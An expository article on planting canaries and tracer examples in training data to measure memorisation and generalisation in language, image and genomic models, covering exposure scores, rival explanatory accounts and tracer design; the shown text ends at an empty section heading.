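# Marked training examples as a test of memorisation and generalisation in trained models

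## What a tracer experiment is and what it measures

In a tracer experiment, a researcher plants marked or invented examples in a model's training data, trains the model, and tests it for the effects of those examples. The mark can be a random number, an invented news event or a deliberately wrong label. Because the researcher made the examples, they know exactly what each one contained, how often and when it appeared in training, and that the model had no other source for it. Researchers rarely know all this about ordinary training data. The method began as a check on whether models leak personal data. Researchers now also use it to study how much of a model's output comes from stored passages and how much from regularities the model learned across many passages.

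### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training sets the weights. A program runs an example through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct one. For a language model, the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms, a token given a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and a token given a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of about 10 bits.

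The program then makes a gradient step. It takes a small batch of examples, works out for each weight which direction of change would lower the average loss on that batch, and moves all the weights a little way in that direction:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient of the loss over the batch

A full pass through the training data is called an epoch, and training may run for several epochs. Each example affects the model only through small changes to the weights, and every later step changes the same weights again. The finished model therefore contains no list of training examples to look through.

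Large language models are usually trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in a huge body of general text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning in which each example has an input, such as a clumsy draft of an email, and a target, such as the polished version. The loss covers only the target's tokens, although the input still affects how the model predicts them. After training, a user supplies a prompt and the model generates a completion, one token at a time.

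### Why a correct output is weak evidence of memory

A model can complete a passage word for word, as if reciting it, even after researchers have filtered its training data to remove such text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives an example in which the prompt lists George Washington and John Adams with their terms of office and breaks off in the middle of the year 1801. The model finishes Adams's dates and goes on to Jefferson and Madison, with the right years and in the same layout. Other documents give the same dates in other wordings, and the first entry of the list sets the format, so a model that has learned the dates and can continue a pattern will produce the exact text. Some of the other passages that were still completed after filtering were even easier to work out, such as the alphabet from K onwards after a prompt that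 ran from A to J.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a test for memorised text in OLMo-2-1B, a small language model with public training data. The researchers gave the model the first 25 tokens of documents from its training set and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. It often did, especially for software licences and other boilerplate. But licences circulate in many near-identical copies, so an exact completion does not show which document the model learned the words from, or whether it learned them from any single document.

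### The logic of a label

Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1950s, since the DNA that a cell makes looks just like the DNA it copied. There were three accounts of how the double-stranded molecule replicates. James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that the two strands separate and each serves as a template for a new partner (the semi-conservative account). On the conservative account, the old double helix stays whole and an entirely new one forms. Max Delbrück proposed that the strands break and rejoin at short intervals, which leaves every strand a patchwork of old and new (the dispersive account). Meselson and Stahl (1958), in *The Replication of DNA in Escherichia coli*, grew bacteria for 14 generations on a heavy isotope of nitrogen, switched them abruptly to ordinary nitrogen, and spun their DNA in a salt solution in which molecules settle at the level that matches their density.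 The accounts made different predictions about where the heavy nitrogen would end up:

| Account | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-conservative | all molecules half heavy | half of them half heavy, half of them light |
| Conservative | half fully heavy, half light | a quarter fully heavy, three quarters light |
| Dispersive | all molecules half heavy | all molecules a quarter heavy |

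After one generation all the DNA was half heavy, which ruled out the conservative account. The next generation ruled out the dispersive account, because half-heavy and light molecules appeared in equal amounts. The label also needed to have no effect of its own. In a later memoir, *How DNA Replicates*, Meselson and Stahl (2019) recall that they first tried 5-bromouracil, which turned out to cause mutations, whereas the bacteria grew normally on heavy nitrogen. A tracer experiment on a model uses the same design. It tests rival accounts that predict different observable results, using a mark that shows where something came from without disturbing the process. However, a model has no equivalent of the heavy atom, which stays in the molecule and can be weighed there.

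### How the method entered machine learning

The work that brought planted secrets into machine learning came from a worry about privacy. Companies were training text-completion systems on people's private messages, and Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, which appeared at a security conference the following year, asked whether such a system might complete a stranger's sentence with somebody else's card number. They called their planted sequences canaries, after the canary in a coal mine. A canary is thus a particular sort of tracer, one that contains a random secret which the model could have only from training. The number of times a tracer appears in the training data is its dose. (If training runs for several epochs, a canary with a dose of one still passes through the network several times.)

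Their basic experiment trained a small network of about 600,000 weights on 5 MB of financial news from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection. They inserted one sentence into this text, "The random number is 281265017". Training for too long is usually suspected when a network memorises, so they stopped when the loss on held-out text was at its lowest. Then they computed the probability that the trained model gave to that sentence and to the same sentence with every other nine-digit number, a billion candidates in all. The model gave the inserted number the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up, 281265117, which differs from it in one digit. The other leading candidates were also mostly close variants.

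The network memorised the canary without storing the whole training text. Carlini and colleagues tested this by reducing each weight from 32 bits to 8, which shrank the model to about 0.6 MB. The news text occupies 1.7 MB when compressed, so the model had no room for a full copy, yet the canary, a useless nine-digit number, still ranked first.

The comparison with other numbers is necessary because a raw probability would have shown little by itself. A model of English gives some sentences a high probability whether or not it has trained on them. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with "Mary had a little lamb" and "correct horse battery staple". Any decent model should give a higher probability to the nursery rhyme, even if only the string of unrelated words was in its training data. The fair comparison for a secret is another secret of the same form that the researcher could have planted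 but did not.

### Exposure

To turn the secret's rank into a score, let *N* be the number of candidate secrets and *r* the rank of the true one when the model's likelihood orders them, with the most likely first. Then

exposure = log₂ *N* − log₂ *r*

The formula comes from a guessing game. A person guessing a random code needs about *N*/2 attempts on average without help, but *r* attempts if they can query the model and try the candidates in its order. The base-2 logarithm of the first number divided by the second is log₂ *N* − log₂ *r* − 1, and Carlini and colleagues dropped the −1 for convenience.

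There are 10,000 possible four-digit codes. If the true code ranks first, its exposure is log₂ 10,000 = 13.29, the maximum. At rank 100, its exposure is log₂ 10,000 − log₂ 100 = 6.64. At rank 5,000 it is 1, and in last place it is 0. Each additional point of exposure halves the fraction of candidates ranked at or above the true code.

A code that never entered the training data also gets a rank, so the score has a chance level above zero. Because the researcher drew the true code at random from the candidates, every rank from 1 to *N* is equally likely if the model was not trained on that code. The model may well rank 1234 above 7093, but this doesn't change the result, because the draw was equally likely to pick any candidate.

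The chance level follows in a few lines. Exposure is at least *x* when *r* is at most *N*/2ˣ, and under a uniform rank the probability of that is about 2⁻ˣ. This equals one half at *x* = 1, so the median exposure by chance is about 1. It equals one quarter at *x* = 2, so a quarter of untrained codes score 2 or more. The mean comes out higher, because a few lucky codes score far above the rest:

mean = (1/*N*) × Σ (log₂ *N* − log₂ *r*) = log₂ *N* − (1/*N*) × log₂(*N*!)

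where the sum runs over all ranks from 1 to *N*. Stirling's approximation, ln(*N*!) ≈ *N* ln *N* − *N*, reduces the right-hand side to 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, sets out these baselines and prefers the median to the mean, since outliers are common in canary experiments.

A single canary with an exposure of 3 is poor evidence, because one untrained code in eight does as well by chance. Among 64 untrained codes, about one should reach an exposure of 6 by chance. A median of 3 over 64 canaries is much stronger evidence. Jagielski shows how to read such a median as the performance of a detector. A detector that flags every code to which the model assigns a higher probability than the median canary catches half of the canaries and, at a median exposure of 3, wrongly flags about one in eight untrained codes.

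Carlini and colleagues could also push the score down to its floor on purpose. They trained their network with differential privacy, a procedure that caps the influence of each example on the weights and adds random noise to hide what is left. With the strictest setting, the canary's estimated exposure was 1.1. With ordinary training it was 31.0. (That second figure lies slightly above the true maximum for a billion candidates, 29.9, because they estimated exposure from a smooth curve that they had fitted to the candidates' scores.)

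The maximum exposure score depends on the number of candidates, so scores from experiments with different numbers of candidates are not directly comparable. In one of their experiments with models that read images, Schwarzschild and colleagues ranked each true code against 19,999 decoys, out of about 8.8 trillion codes that the format allows. The maximum score in that experiment is 14.29, which shows only that a canary ranked above all the decoys, not how it would rank against the untested codes.

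The other caution is that a high rank does not guarantee that the model will generate the secret word for word when prompted. The canary in the Penn Treebank experiment ranked first among a billion candidates, yet the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, while the planted number starts with 2. Choosing the most probable digit at each step would therefore have failed at the first digit. Carlini and colleagues had to search over many partial numbers to extract such canaries. In tests with about a billion candidates, that search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. Exposure thus detects weak memorisation that generation misses, so it is sensible to report both.

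Exposure uses a single model to compare a planted secret with secrets left out of the training data. Counterfactual memorisation instead compares models trained with an example to models trained without it.

### Verbatim, factual and stylistic memorisation

A random code has wording but no meaning, so it can only test whether a model has memorised wording. People mostly want other things from a language model. *FICTIONALQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three meanings of "memorisation", which an encyclopedia article about cats' eyes can illustrate.

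Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word. The usual test prompts the model with the first part of the passage and checks whether the completion matches the rest exactly. Factual memorisation is the ability to use a fact from the passage in wordings the model was not trained on. For example, the model can answer the question "Why do cats see well in the dark?" even though the answer appeared in training only as a sentence in an article. Stylistic memorisation is the ability to reproduce an article's formatting and characteristic phrases when writing about a different subject.

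A model can memorise a document word for word and also learn facts or styles from it, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that models very often learn facts and styles without memorising any of the documents that contain them word for word. A model that fails a verbatim test on a passage may therefore still have learned from it.

The fact about cats' eyes would make a bad tracer because it is all over the web, and nobody can count how often it appeared in a model's training data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues instead had a language model write documents about invented events, in styles such as news articles and blog posts, along with matching questions. Before training on these documents, the models they tested could complete almost none of them word for word. The same was true throughout training for the documents the researchers held back. The wording of a question can sometimes suggest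 a plausible answer, even when the event is invented, so the researchers put every question to GPT-4o without the supporting document. In their multiple-choice tests, they counted only the questions it could not answer.

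## State the rival accounts and what each predicts

A tracer experiment, like Meselson and Stahl's work on DNA, has to start from rival accounts with different predictions. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to polish emails. One training email comes from an invented employee, Noel Adler, and ends with his four-digit code, 2893. Later the model writes 2893 at the end of another email from Adler. At least five accounts could explain this, and they predict different behaviour from the model once a researcher changes the prompt or the training data.

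### Five accounts of the same output

The simplest account is that training linked one text to one context. On this account, Adler's name, his address and the words around them raise the probability of the digits 2, 8, 9, 3, and other contexts do not. Schwarzschild and colleagues deliberately created this situation in some of their email-rewriting runs by blanking out the code in the draft and leaving it in the target, so the model could predict the code only by learning which digits went with which sender. When each canary appeared 16 times, the small language model Qwen3-1.7B could often generate the code exactly from a prompt that did not contain it.

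The model may instead have assembled the output from several passages that overlap with it. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measured how much such overlap contributes. The researchers generated 100-token canaries that read like ordinary text and gave each one an even chance of entering training. Each included canary was accompanied by a set of altered copies. After training, the researchers checked how well the model's probabilities separated the included canaries from the excluded ones, and worked out how many exact copies would have given the same separation. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, one of four small models, an altered copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced was worth 0.65 of an exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, it was worth 0.19. Copies cut into 20-token pieces, with one random token between the pieces, were worth 0.83, against 0.48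 when the pieces were scattered separately through the training data. Every included canary also had one exact copy in the training data, so the results show that overlapping passages strengthen the memory of a text, but not how much memory they could build up without that copy.

A model may also store a fact apart from its wording (factual memorisation), in this case the fact that Adler's code is 2893. Shilov and colleagues had other language models paraphrase the canaries, and found that a paraphrase was worth only 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy. Paraphrases that shared more runs of words with the original were worth more. A copy with 15 random replacements was worth 0.43, even though the replacements badly distort the meaning. Most of the effect therefore came from shared words. But Shilov and colleagues measured the probability of the original wording. A model could learn everything a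 paraphrase states and still give the original wording little extra probability, so these figures are weak evidence against factual memorisation.

Another account is that the model has learned a rule or the general distribution of such texts, so its output does not depend on any particular passage. If every employee's code were the year of joining followed by a department number, a model that had learned this scheme could produce Adler's code without training on his email. Models can exactly complete some text they were not trained on in this way, such as the list of presidents.

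Finally, the answer may come from the prompt. If the draft email already contains the code, the model only has to copy it. When Schwarzschild and colleagues left the code visible in the training drafts and put a different code in the draft at test time, the model always produced the new one. In other runs they wrote the code in the draft in binary, so the model had to decode it. Copying is also a rule the model has learned, but it needs its own row in the table because the content of the answer comes from the prompt, and a researcher who overlooks this will count copying as memory.

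### Predictions

The table shows what each account predicts if it is the whole explanation. In column (b), the exact text was never in training but related passages may have been. Column (c) concerns a new item, such as an employee who appears in no training email.

| Account | (a) Prompt reworded | (b) Exact text never trained on | (c) Untrained item of the same kind | (d) Secret in the prompt replaced |
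|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text tied to one context | recall drops sharply | no recall | chance | old secret |
| Assembly from overlapping passages | recall drops as the overlap shrinks | recall if enough passages overlap | chance, or a mixture of similar passages | old secret, while the rest still overlaps |
| Fact stored apart from its wording | correct | correct if other passages state the fact | chance | old secret |
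| Rule or general distribution | correct | correct if the rule settles the answer | correct if the rule settles the answer | whatever the rule gives for the new prompt |
| Copying or decoding the prompt | correct while the prompt holds the answer | correct while the prompt holds the answer | correct while the prompt holds the answer | new secret |

No single column separates all five accounts. A model could answer a reworded prompt correctly by recalling a stored fact, applying a rule or copying. Replacing the secret separates copying from the three accounts in which the model has stored something about Adler. Asking about an employee the model was not trained on, with no code in the prompt, separates those three from a rule. Distinguishing the three from each other requires varying the prompt's wording and controlling which overlapping passages enter training.

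No rule leads to the random code 2893, so a model that had learned only the general form of the emails would do no better than chance at producing it, provided the code is not in the prompt.

### The accounts can hold together

A single model can store some texts word for word, work out others from patterns and copy still others from the prompt. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) estimated such a mixture for Pythia, a family of language models trained on a public dataset. They gave a model 32 tokens of training text, kept the sequences for which it produced the next 32 exactly, and sorted these into three groups. "Recitation" covers sequences with at least six duplicates in the training data. "Reconstruction" covers simple patterns, such as a repeated phrase or a series of numbers that counts upwards. "Recollection" covers everything else.

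Recitation made up most of the total at every model size. The share of recollection grew from 4.49% in the model with 70 million weights to 11.34% in the one with 12 billion, while reconstruction barely grew. As the largest model trained, the share of recitation fell and that of recollection rose, until reconstruction suddenly increased about 86% of the way through.

These groups describe the sequences and only indirectly what the model did with them. A software licence with many duplicates counts as recitation even if the model could have worked out its wording from other licences. The findings of Prashanth and colleagues are also in tension with those of Shilov and colleagues. Among the rare sequences that Prashanth and colleagues classed as candidates for recollection, those with more near-matches in the training data were no more likely to be memorised, and sometimes less. This is possibly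 because the near-matches counted had similar openings but could continue differently, and so competed with the sequence. Shilov and colleagues planted their altered copies themselves, which makes their result better evidence about cause.

Image models show a similar mixture. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. He trained them on sets of different sizes, generated four times as many images as each set contained, and measured how close each image was to its nearest neighbours. Images close to a training image counted as memorised. Those far from all training images but close to other generated ones counted as spurious, because the model kept returning to a pattern that was not in its data. Those far from both counted as generalised. With more training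 images, the memorised share fell and the generalised share rose. Spurious images peaked around the transition from memorisation to generalisation. Larger networks needed more training images to reach that transition.

### A worked example with four points

An example with four training points shows how a tracer distinguishes a store from a rule, and how a badly chosen test can miss the difference. The points are x = 0, 1, 2, 3, with labels y = x. One model is a nearest-neighbour store, which keeps the four points and gives any input the label of the closest one. The other is a least-squares line, the straight line that minimises the sum of the squared differences between its predictions and the labels. Both models reproduce all four labels exactly, so accuracy on the training data does not distinguish them.

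Now let the tracer raise the label at x = 3 by 1, from 3 to 4, and fit both models again. The store's predictions at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 change by 0, 0, 0, 1. For the line, the changes follow from the formula for its predictions. A least-squares line passes through the point of averages (x̄, ȳ), and its slope is Σ(xⱼ − x̄)yⱼ / S, where S = Σ(xⱼ − x̄)². Its prediction at any x is therefore a weighted sum of the *n* training labels:

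ŷ(x) = Σ h(x, xⱼ) yⱼ, with h(x, xⱼ) = 1/*n* + (x − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)/S

For the training points, these weights form a matrix H, and the predictions are ŷ = Hy. Statisticians call H the hat matrix, because it puts the hat on y. In general H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, where X here has a column of ones and a column with the x values. With *n* = 4, x̄ = 1.5 and S = 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5, the weights are:

| Prediction at | Label at x = 0 | Label at x = 1 | Label at x = 2 | Label at x = 3 |
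|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| x = 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| x = 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| x = 3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Each entry is how much the prediction in that row rises when the label in that column rises by 1. The tracer raises only the label at x = 3, so the predictions change by the amounts in the last column, which are −0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The new line is y = 1.3x − 0.2. Because the line tilts, the prediction at x = 0 falls even though the tracer raised a label.

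The largest gap between the two models is at x = 2, where the line moves by 0.4 and the store does not move. At x = 4 the line changes by 1/4 + (2.5 × 1.5)/5 = 1. The store changes by 1 too, since the closest training point to 4 is the tracer itself. A researcher who measured the tracer's effect only at x = 4 would learn nothing about which model they had. (Without any tracer, the two models do give different answers there: the store answers 3 and the line 4. The change that the tracer causes is the same.)

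### English verbs at controlled frequencies

An early test of this kind on a language model, *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (Wei, Garrette and colleagues, 2021), examined English grammar in BERT, a Google model that learns to fill gaps in sentences. Given "The section … nothing to the info", the model should score "adds" higher than "add", because the subject is singular. A model could get this right by applying a rule of agreement, or by keeping statistics on which nouns and verbs occur together.

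Wei and colleagues wrote down three hypotheses in advance. An ideal rule-follower would do equally well on common and rare words. A learner of specific word combinations would fail on a subject and verb that had never occurred together. A hybrid would learn the rule but sometimes misclassify a word as singular or plural. It should make more errors on rare words, and those errors should match its misclassifications.

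The researchers trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia so that they would know exactly what was in its training data. They tested it on natural sentences and on grammatical nonsense such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect", in which the subject is the only clue to the right verb form. The table gives the error rates in per cent. "Seen" means that the subject and verb had occurred in the same training sentence at least once.

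| Method | Natural, seen | Natural, unseen | Nonsense, seen | Nonsense, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more frequent verb form | 39.1 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Choose the more frequent subject–verb pair | 22.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| BERT | 3.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |

A model that had only memorised pairs would have to guess on unseen ones. BERT did far better than guessing, so it had learned something more general than individual pairs. But it still did somewhat worse on unseen pairs than on seen ones, whereas an ideal rule-follower would do equally well on both.

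These figures are correlations, and common words differ from rare ones in many ways. Wei and colleagues therefore removed every sentence that contained any of 60 chosen verbs, then put back a fixed number. They trained nine versions of BERT on data in which every singular and plural form of these verbs appeared between 1 and 10,000 times. The error rate fell steadily as the number of appearances rose. In further runs they held one form at 100 or 1,000 appearances and varied the other from 1 to 10,000. The more common the competing form was, the more often the model wrongly chose it.

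To find the source of the errors, the researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect from BERT's internal activations whether a subject or verb was singular or plural. For rare verbs, the probes failed about as often as BERT did, as the hybrid hypothesis predicts. BERT seemed to have learned the rule but not whether the verb form was singular or plural. When the errors came from competition with a more common form of the verb, the probe classified the rarer form as well as before, but BERT still predicted the common one. That looks more like learning specific words.

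Wei and colleagues concluded that the hybrid account fitted best but did not explain an extra bias towards frequent forms. They could not tell whether that bias overrides the rule or whether BERT has no rule in those cases. A probe shows only that a classifier can extract the information from BERT's activations, and BERT may not use it.

### An artificial language with missing word pairs

English has more regularities than anyone can list, so a researcher cannot calculate how well a model should do if it has learned all the rules and memorised nothing. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) avoided this problem in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* by using artificial languages whose rules they had written.

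The language in their first study has 250 words in five categories of 50. A word from category M always comes directly before one from category N, and a P word always comes before a Q word. The fifth category supplies filler. Each of the 2,500 possible MN pairs and 2,500 possible PQ pairs occurred in exactly one five-word sequence. The researchers set aside a tenth of the sequences for testing, so the pairs in them were absent from training, although the model had trained on each word in other pairs. They then measured the total probability the model gave to N words after the M word in a test sequence, which would be 0.2 by chance. In a four-layer network of width 32, this probability was close to 1 after about 1,000 training steps, but it declined later in a run of 500,000 steps. It declined more in a network of width 128.

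This measure has the same weakness as the probe at x = 4. Each M word occurred in training with about 40 of the 50 N words. A plain table of pairs would also score 1, because it would put all its probability on those 40 words, which are all N words. Distinguishing the table from a rule about categories would require checking the probability of the particular partner missing from training.

Wang and colleagues also tested more directly for categories. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. They averaged the embeddings of all the M words and of all the P words, then fed the model points on the line between the two averages. These points don't correspond to any word, so a table of pairs has no entries for them. After 300 training steps, the network of width 128 predicted N words near the M end and Q words near the P end. Much later in training, it gave N words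 little probability even at the average M embedding, though it still predicted them from real M words.

The second study has a stricter standard. Here the language has 60 words in six categories of ten, and each sentence consists of one word from each of A, B, C, D and E in that order, with a U word at the beginning or the end. The researchers trained on 50,000 of the 100,000 possible ABCDE combinations, each with all 20 placements of a U word, which makes a million sentences. They measured how many bits the model needed for a sentence, which is its loss added up over the six words:

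- A model that knows nothing about the language needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits.
- A model that knows the grammar and nothing about which sentences were in training needs 1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.93 bits. The extra bit is for the position of the U word.

The difference is −14.51 bits. If a model compresses the training sentences by more than this on average, it must have information about which combinations were in training. At first the scores for trained and untrained combinations fell together towards this value in all three networks that Wang and colleagues tested. In the smallest network, with one layer, the scores stayed near it for the whole million steps. In the largest, with four layers, the scores for trained sentences fell below it and those for untrained sentences rose well above it. By the end, the largest network gave nearly every sampled training sentence a higher probability than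 the untrained sentences in the comparison. The pattern held in all three repetitions with different random seeds.

Even a network that had memorised the million training sentences perfectly would need log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 bits per sentence, only one bit fewer than the grammar. Most of the gap between trained and untrained sentences in the largest network must therefore come from untrained sentences losing probability.

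Wang and colleagues conclude that models form categories from the start and rely on memorised sequences only later. They contrast this with a proposal by Morris and colleagues that a model memorises until its capacity is full and only then generalises. The second study supports generalisation before memory of whole sentences, but it cannot show that the early generalisation rests on categories. Each adjacent pair of words, such as a particular A word and B word, occurs in about 500 of the training combinations, so a table of pairs could reach the −14.51-bit line without any categories. The order also need not hold for canaries, because Wang and colleagues limit their claim to data with patterns to learn, and a random code has none.

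The calculation applies to canaries. In expectation, a model needs at least log₂ 10,000 = 13.29 bits per code for four-digit codes that a researcher drew at random and kept out of training. If it averages clearly fewer bits per code over a large set of codes planted in the training data, with no code in the prompt, it has stored information about them.

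## Choose the kind of tracer

A random four-digit code is a good test of storage because a model can't work it out from a rule, but it resembles very little else in a training set. A researcher can instead plant an unlikely but readable phrase, an ordinary passage repeated more often than usual, or a statistical mark, which is a small signal spread over many training examples and detected with a significance test. (Later sections cover invented events, false labels and source tags.) The choice of tracer determines which of the five accounts the experiment can separate, and whether the tracer will still be in the data when training starts, since developers often filter their data and remove duplicates.

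| Tracer | What it can separate | How natural it is | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | storage from a rule; with reworded prompts, also a stored text from a stored fact | natural in an email signature, odd in most prose | filters for personal data or gibberish; duplicate removal cuts the dose |
| Unlikely but readable phrase | storage from general knowledge of the language; with altered copies, also the effect of overlap | ranges from ordinary prose to near-nonsense | filters for improbable text; duplicate removal cuts the dose |
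| Repeated natural passage | little by itself, since the model may work out the text or learn it from near-duplicates | fully natural | duplicate removal cuts the dose |
| Statistical mark | none of the accounts; it shows only that the marked data influenced the model | usually unnoticeable | an analysis that looks for the mark |

### Random codes and rare tokens

Different random-looking canaries can give very different readings in the same model. *Train Once, Answer All* describes a pretraining run that compared three kinds. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights from scratch on 210 billion tokens, with the data for several experiments mixed in. For this experiment they took everyday dialogues and added one of three endings:

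- random tokens
- a single rare token, repeated to fill the required length
- the tokens that an existing model of the same design rated least likely

The endings were 1, 8 or 32 tokens long, and each dialogue appeared 1, 4 or 16 times. Each combination had 4,000 dialogues, and the researchers kept nearly 35,000 more out of training. They then ran a membership test, which uses a model's loss on a text to guess whether it was in the training data. Like exposure, such a test can detect memorisation too weak for exact recovery.

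Rare tokens gave the strongest signal, followed by the model's least likely tokens and then random tokens. The experiment replicates an earlier fine-tuning experiment by Panda and colleagues, which found the same order. Rare tokens gave some signal after a single appearance, and 16 appearances doubled the measured risk. The other two kinds gave a substantial signal only at 16 appearances. A researcher who had planted only random tokens, four times each, would have reported little or no memorisation in a model where rare tokens revealed some. Rare tokens probably give a stronger signal partly because few other training passages contain them, so later gradient steps overwrite less of what the model learned about them.

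The researchers used nine rare tokens, one for each combination of length and dose, so each token ended 4,000 different dialogues. The model could therefore have learned the token as a common ending instead of memorising any single dialogue. This effect would cancel out if the held-out dialogues ended with the same token, but could inflate the signal if they didn't. A canary meant to test whether a model has stored one particular text needs a secret that appears in no other text.

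Length also matters, but its effect depends on the test. In the pretraining run, longer rare-token endings tended to be easier to detect. That makes sense for a membership test, which can add up evidence over many tokens. Exact recovery gets harder with length because every token must be right. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 and samples from its own probabilities, it will reproduce an 8-token string in about 43% of attempts and a 32-token string in about 3%.

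Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, found that longer canaries were recovered more often from one model and less often from another. They planted random strings of the four DNA letters in small fine-tuning sets and increased the length of the strings from 32 to 128 letters. On a background of random sequences, the share of canaries recovered rose from 36% to 62% in a small transformer they built for the study, and fell from 74% to 20% in HyenaDNA, a convolutional model. But the small transformer's loss on each canary letter was almost as high as if it had been guessing among the four, so it is unclear how it could have recovered most of the strings.

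### Unlikely but readable phrases

Mapmakers have long added fictitious streets to their maps to catch people who copy them, and dictionary editors have invented names for the same purpose. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tried this on a language model in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024). They used another model, LLaMA-2 7B, to write "trap sequences" of 25, 50 or 100 tokens, and sorted them by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 50 means the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

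Meeus and colleagues inserted one trap into each of a set of public-domain books, repeating it up to 1,000 times at random places. The books then went into the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on 3 trillion tokens. For comparison, they generated more traps in the same way and left them out of the training data.

The researchers scored detection by AUC, the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen trained item above a randomly chosen untrained one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Short and medium-length traps repeated 100 times were undetectable, as were real sentences from the books repeated the same number of times. Traps of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times reached an AUC of 0.748. The model went through these books twice, so it trained on each of those traps 2,000 times.

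That is far more repetition than the single appearance at which rare tokens gave a signal. However, the two runs differ in the model, the test and the amount of other training data, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the tracer alone. The comparison within the trap experiment is cleaner. Among long traps repeated 1,000 times, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable wording to about 0.8 for the least predictable.

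Improbable wording makes a trap easier to detect in the model, but also easier to find in the data. A filter that drops text with high perplexity would remove the most effective traps first, and a thousand exact copies of one sentence are an obvious target for duplicate removal. Meeus and colleagues reply that website owners can hide traps where automated scrapers will still collect them, and that fine-grained duplicate removal takes a lot of computation at this scale. A researcher can also alter each copy slightly to get past a search for exact duplicates. Shilov and colleagues found that altered copies still strengthen a model's memory of a text.

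A trap can distinguish storage from general knowledge of English if the comparison traps come from the same generator. Most traps contain no fact to ask a question about, so they are of little use for detecting a stored fact.

Weinberg (2026), in *SIGIL*, proposes a wider choice of readable canaries:

- a rare but real word, such as "vellichor"
- an invented technical phrase, such as one about "the Weinberg transform"
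- a consistent change in the order of adjectives and nouns
- a plausible but distinctive claim about the document's subject
- a unique identifier in the comments of computer code

The list is useful because the canaries should fail in different ways. For example, paraphrasing would destroy an unusual word order but might preserve a claim. However, Weinberg trained no models, so his figures on how well each kind works are not evidence about real ones. He simulated the scores by drawing numbers from a bell curve and shifting them for "trained" models by amounts he had set in advance, partly based on earlier literature. His ranking of the five kinds and his finding that detection survives complete paraphrasing follow from those settings.

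### Repeated natural passages

An ordinary passage seems the most realistic tracer, since people mostly worry about models memorising ordinary text. It is also the hardest to interpret, because a model may complete it without having stored it. In *Train Once, Answer All*, the researchers took 1,000 passages that an existing model could complete word for word, removed every exact copy from the training data, and trained the model again. The new model still completed 74.4% of the passages exactly.

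Comparing passages that happen to occur often with ones that occur rarely does not solve this. Meeus and colleagues point out that a sequence with many copies might be a footer that a publisher puts in every book, while one with a few copies might come from a novel that appears in the data several times. Any difference in memorisation could then come from the kind of text as well as the number of copies.

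A researcher can avoid that problem by choosing at random which passages to repeat and which to leave out. Such an experiment can measure the effect of repetition on realistic text, but it doesn't reveal how the model produces the passage. If the developer removes duplicates, a passage planted 100 times may also end up in the training data only once, so the researcher would be testing a different number of repetitions than intended.

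### Finding tracers in the training data

Nemecek and colleagues tested whether someone who inspects the training data could pick out the canaries. They added 100 random 64-letter canaries to each training set of 1,000 DNA sequences, which were 256 letters long. A quarter of the canaries appeared once, and the other quarters appeared 5, 10 and 20 times. The resulting 900 copies made up nearly half of the sequences in the final set.

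Nemecek and colleagues then tried to separate canaries from training sequences by simple features, such as a sequence's proportion of the letters G and C or its number of different three-letter combinations. On random data and on three sets of real DNA, the AUC for every feature was between 0.485 and 0.511. A classifier that combined the features did no better. They concluded that a practitioner could not reliably tell canaries from training sequences.

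The reported figures cast doubt on this. Sequence length was one of the features, and it should have separated 64-letter canaries from 256-letter training sequences perfectly, but its AUC was 0.506, close to chance. The count of distinct three-letter combinations should also have worked well, because a random string of 64 letters contains on average about 62% of the 64 possible combinations, while one of 256 letters contains about 98%. Yet that feature scored no better than chance even on the random data. These results suggest an error in the test, so the test isn't good evidence that the canaries were hard to find.

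The test also didn't search for duplicates, the obvious way to find repeated canaries. Two random 64-letter strings almost never match by chance, so 20 identical ones would stand out. Removing the extra copies would reduce each canary's dose to one copy, which would ruin an experiment on the effect of dose.

Researchers who run the training themselves can plant tracers after filtering and duplicate removal. Statistical marks are most useful to authors who want to know whether somebody else trained on their work, since they can't add tracers at that stage.

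### A statistical mark in images

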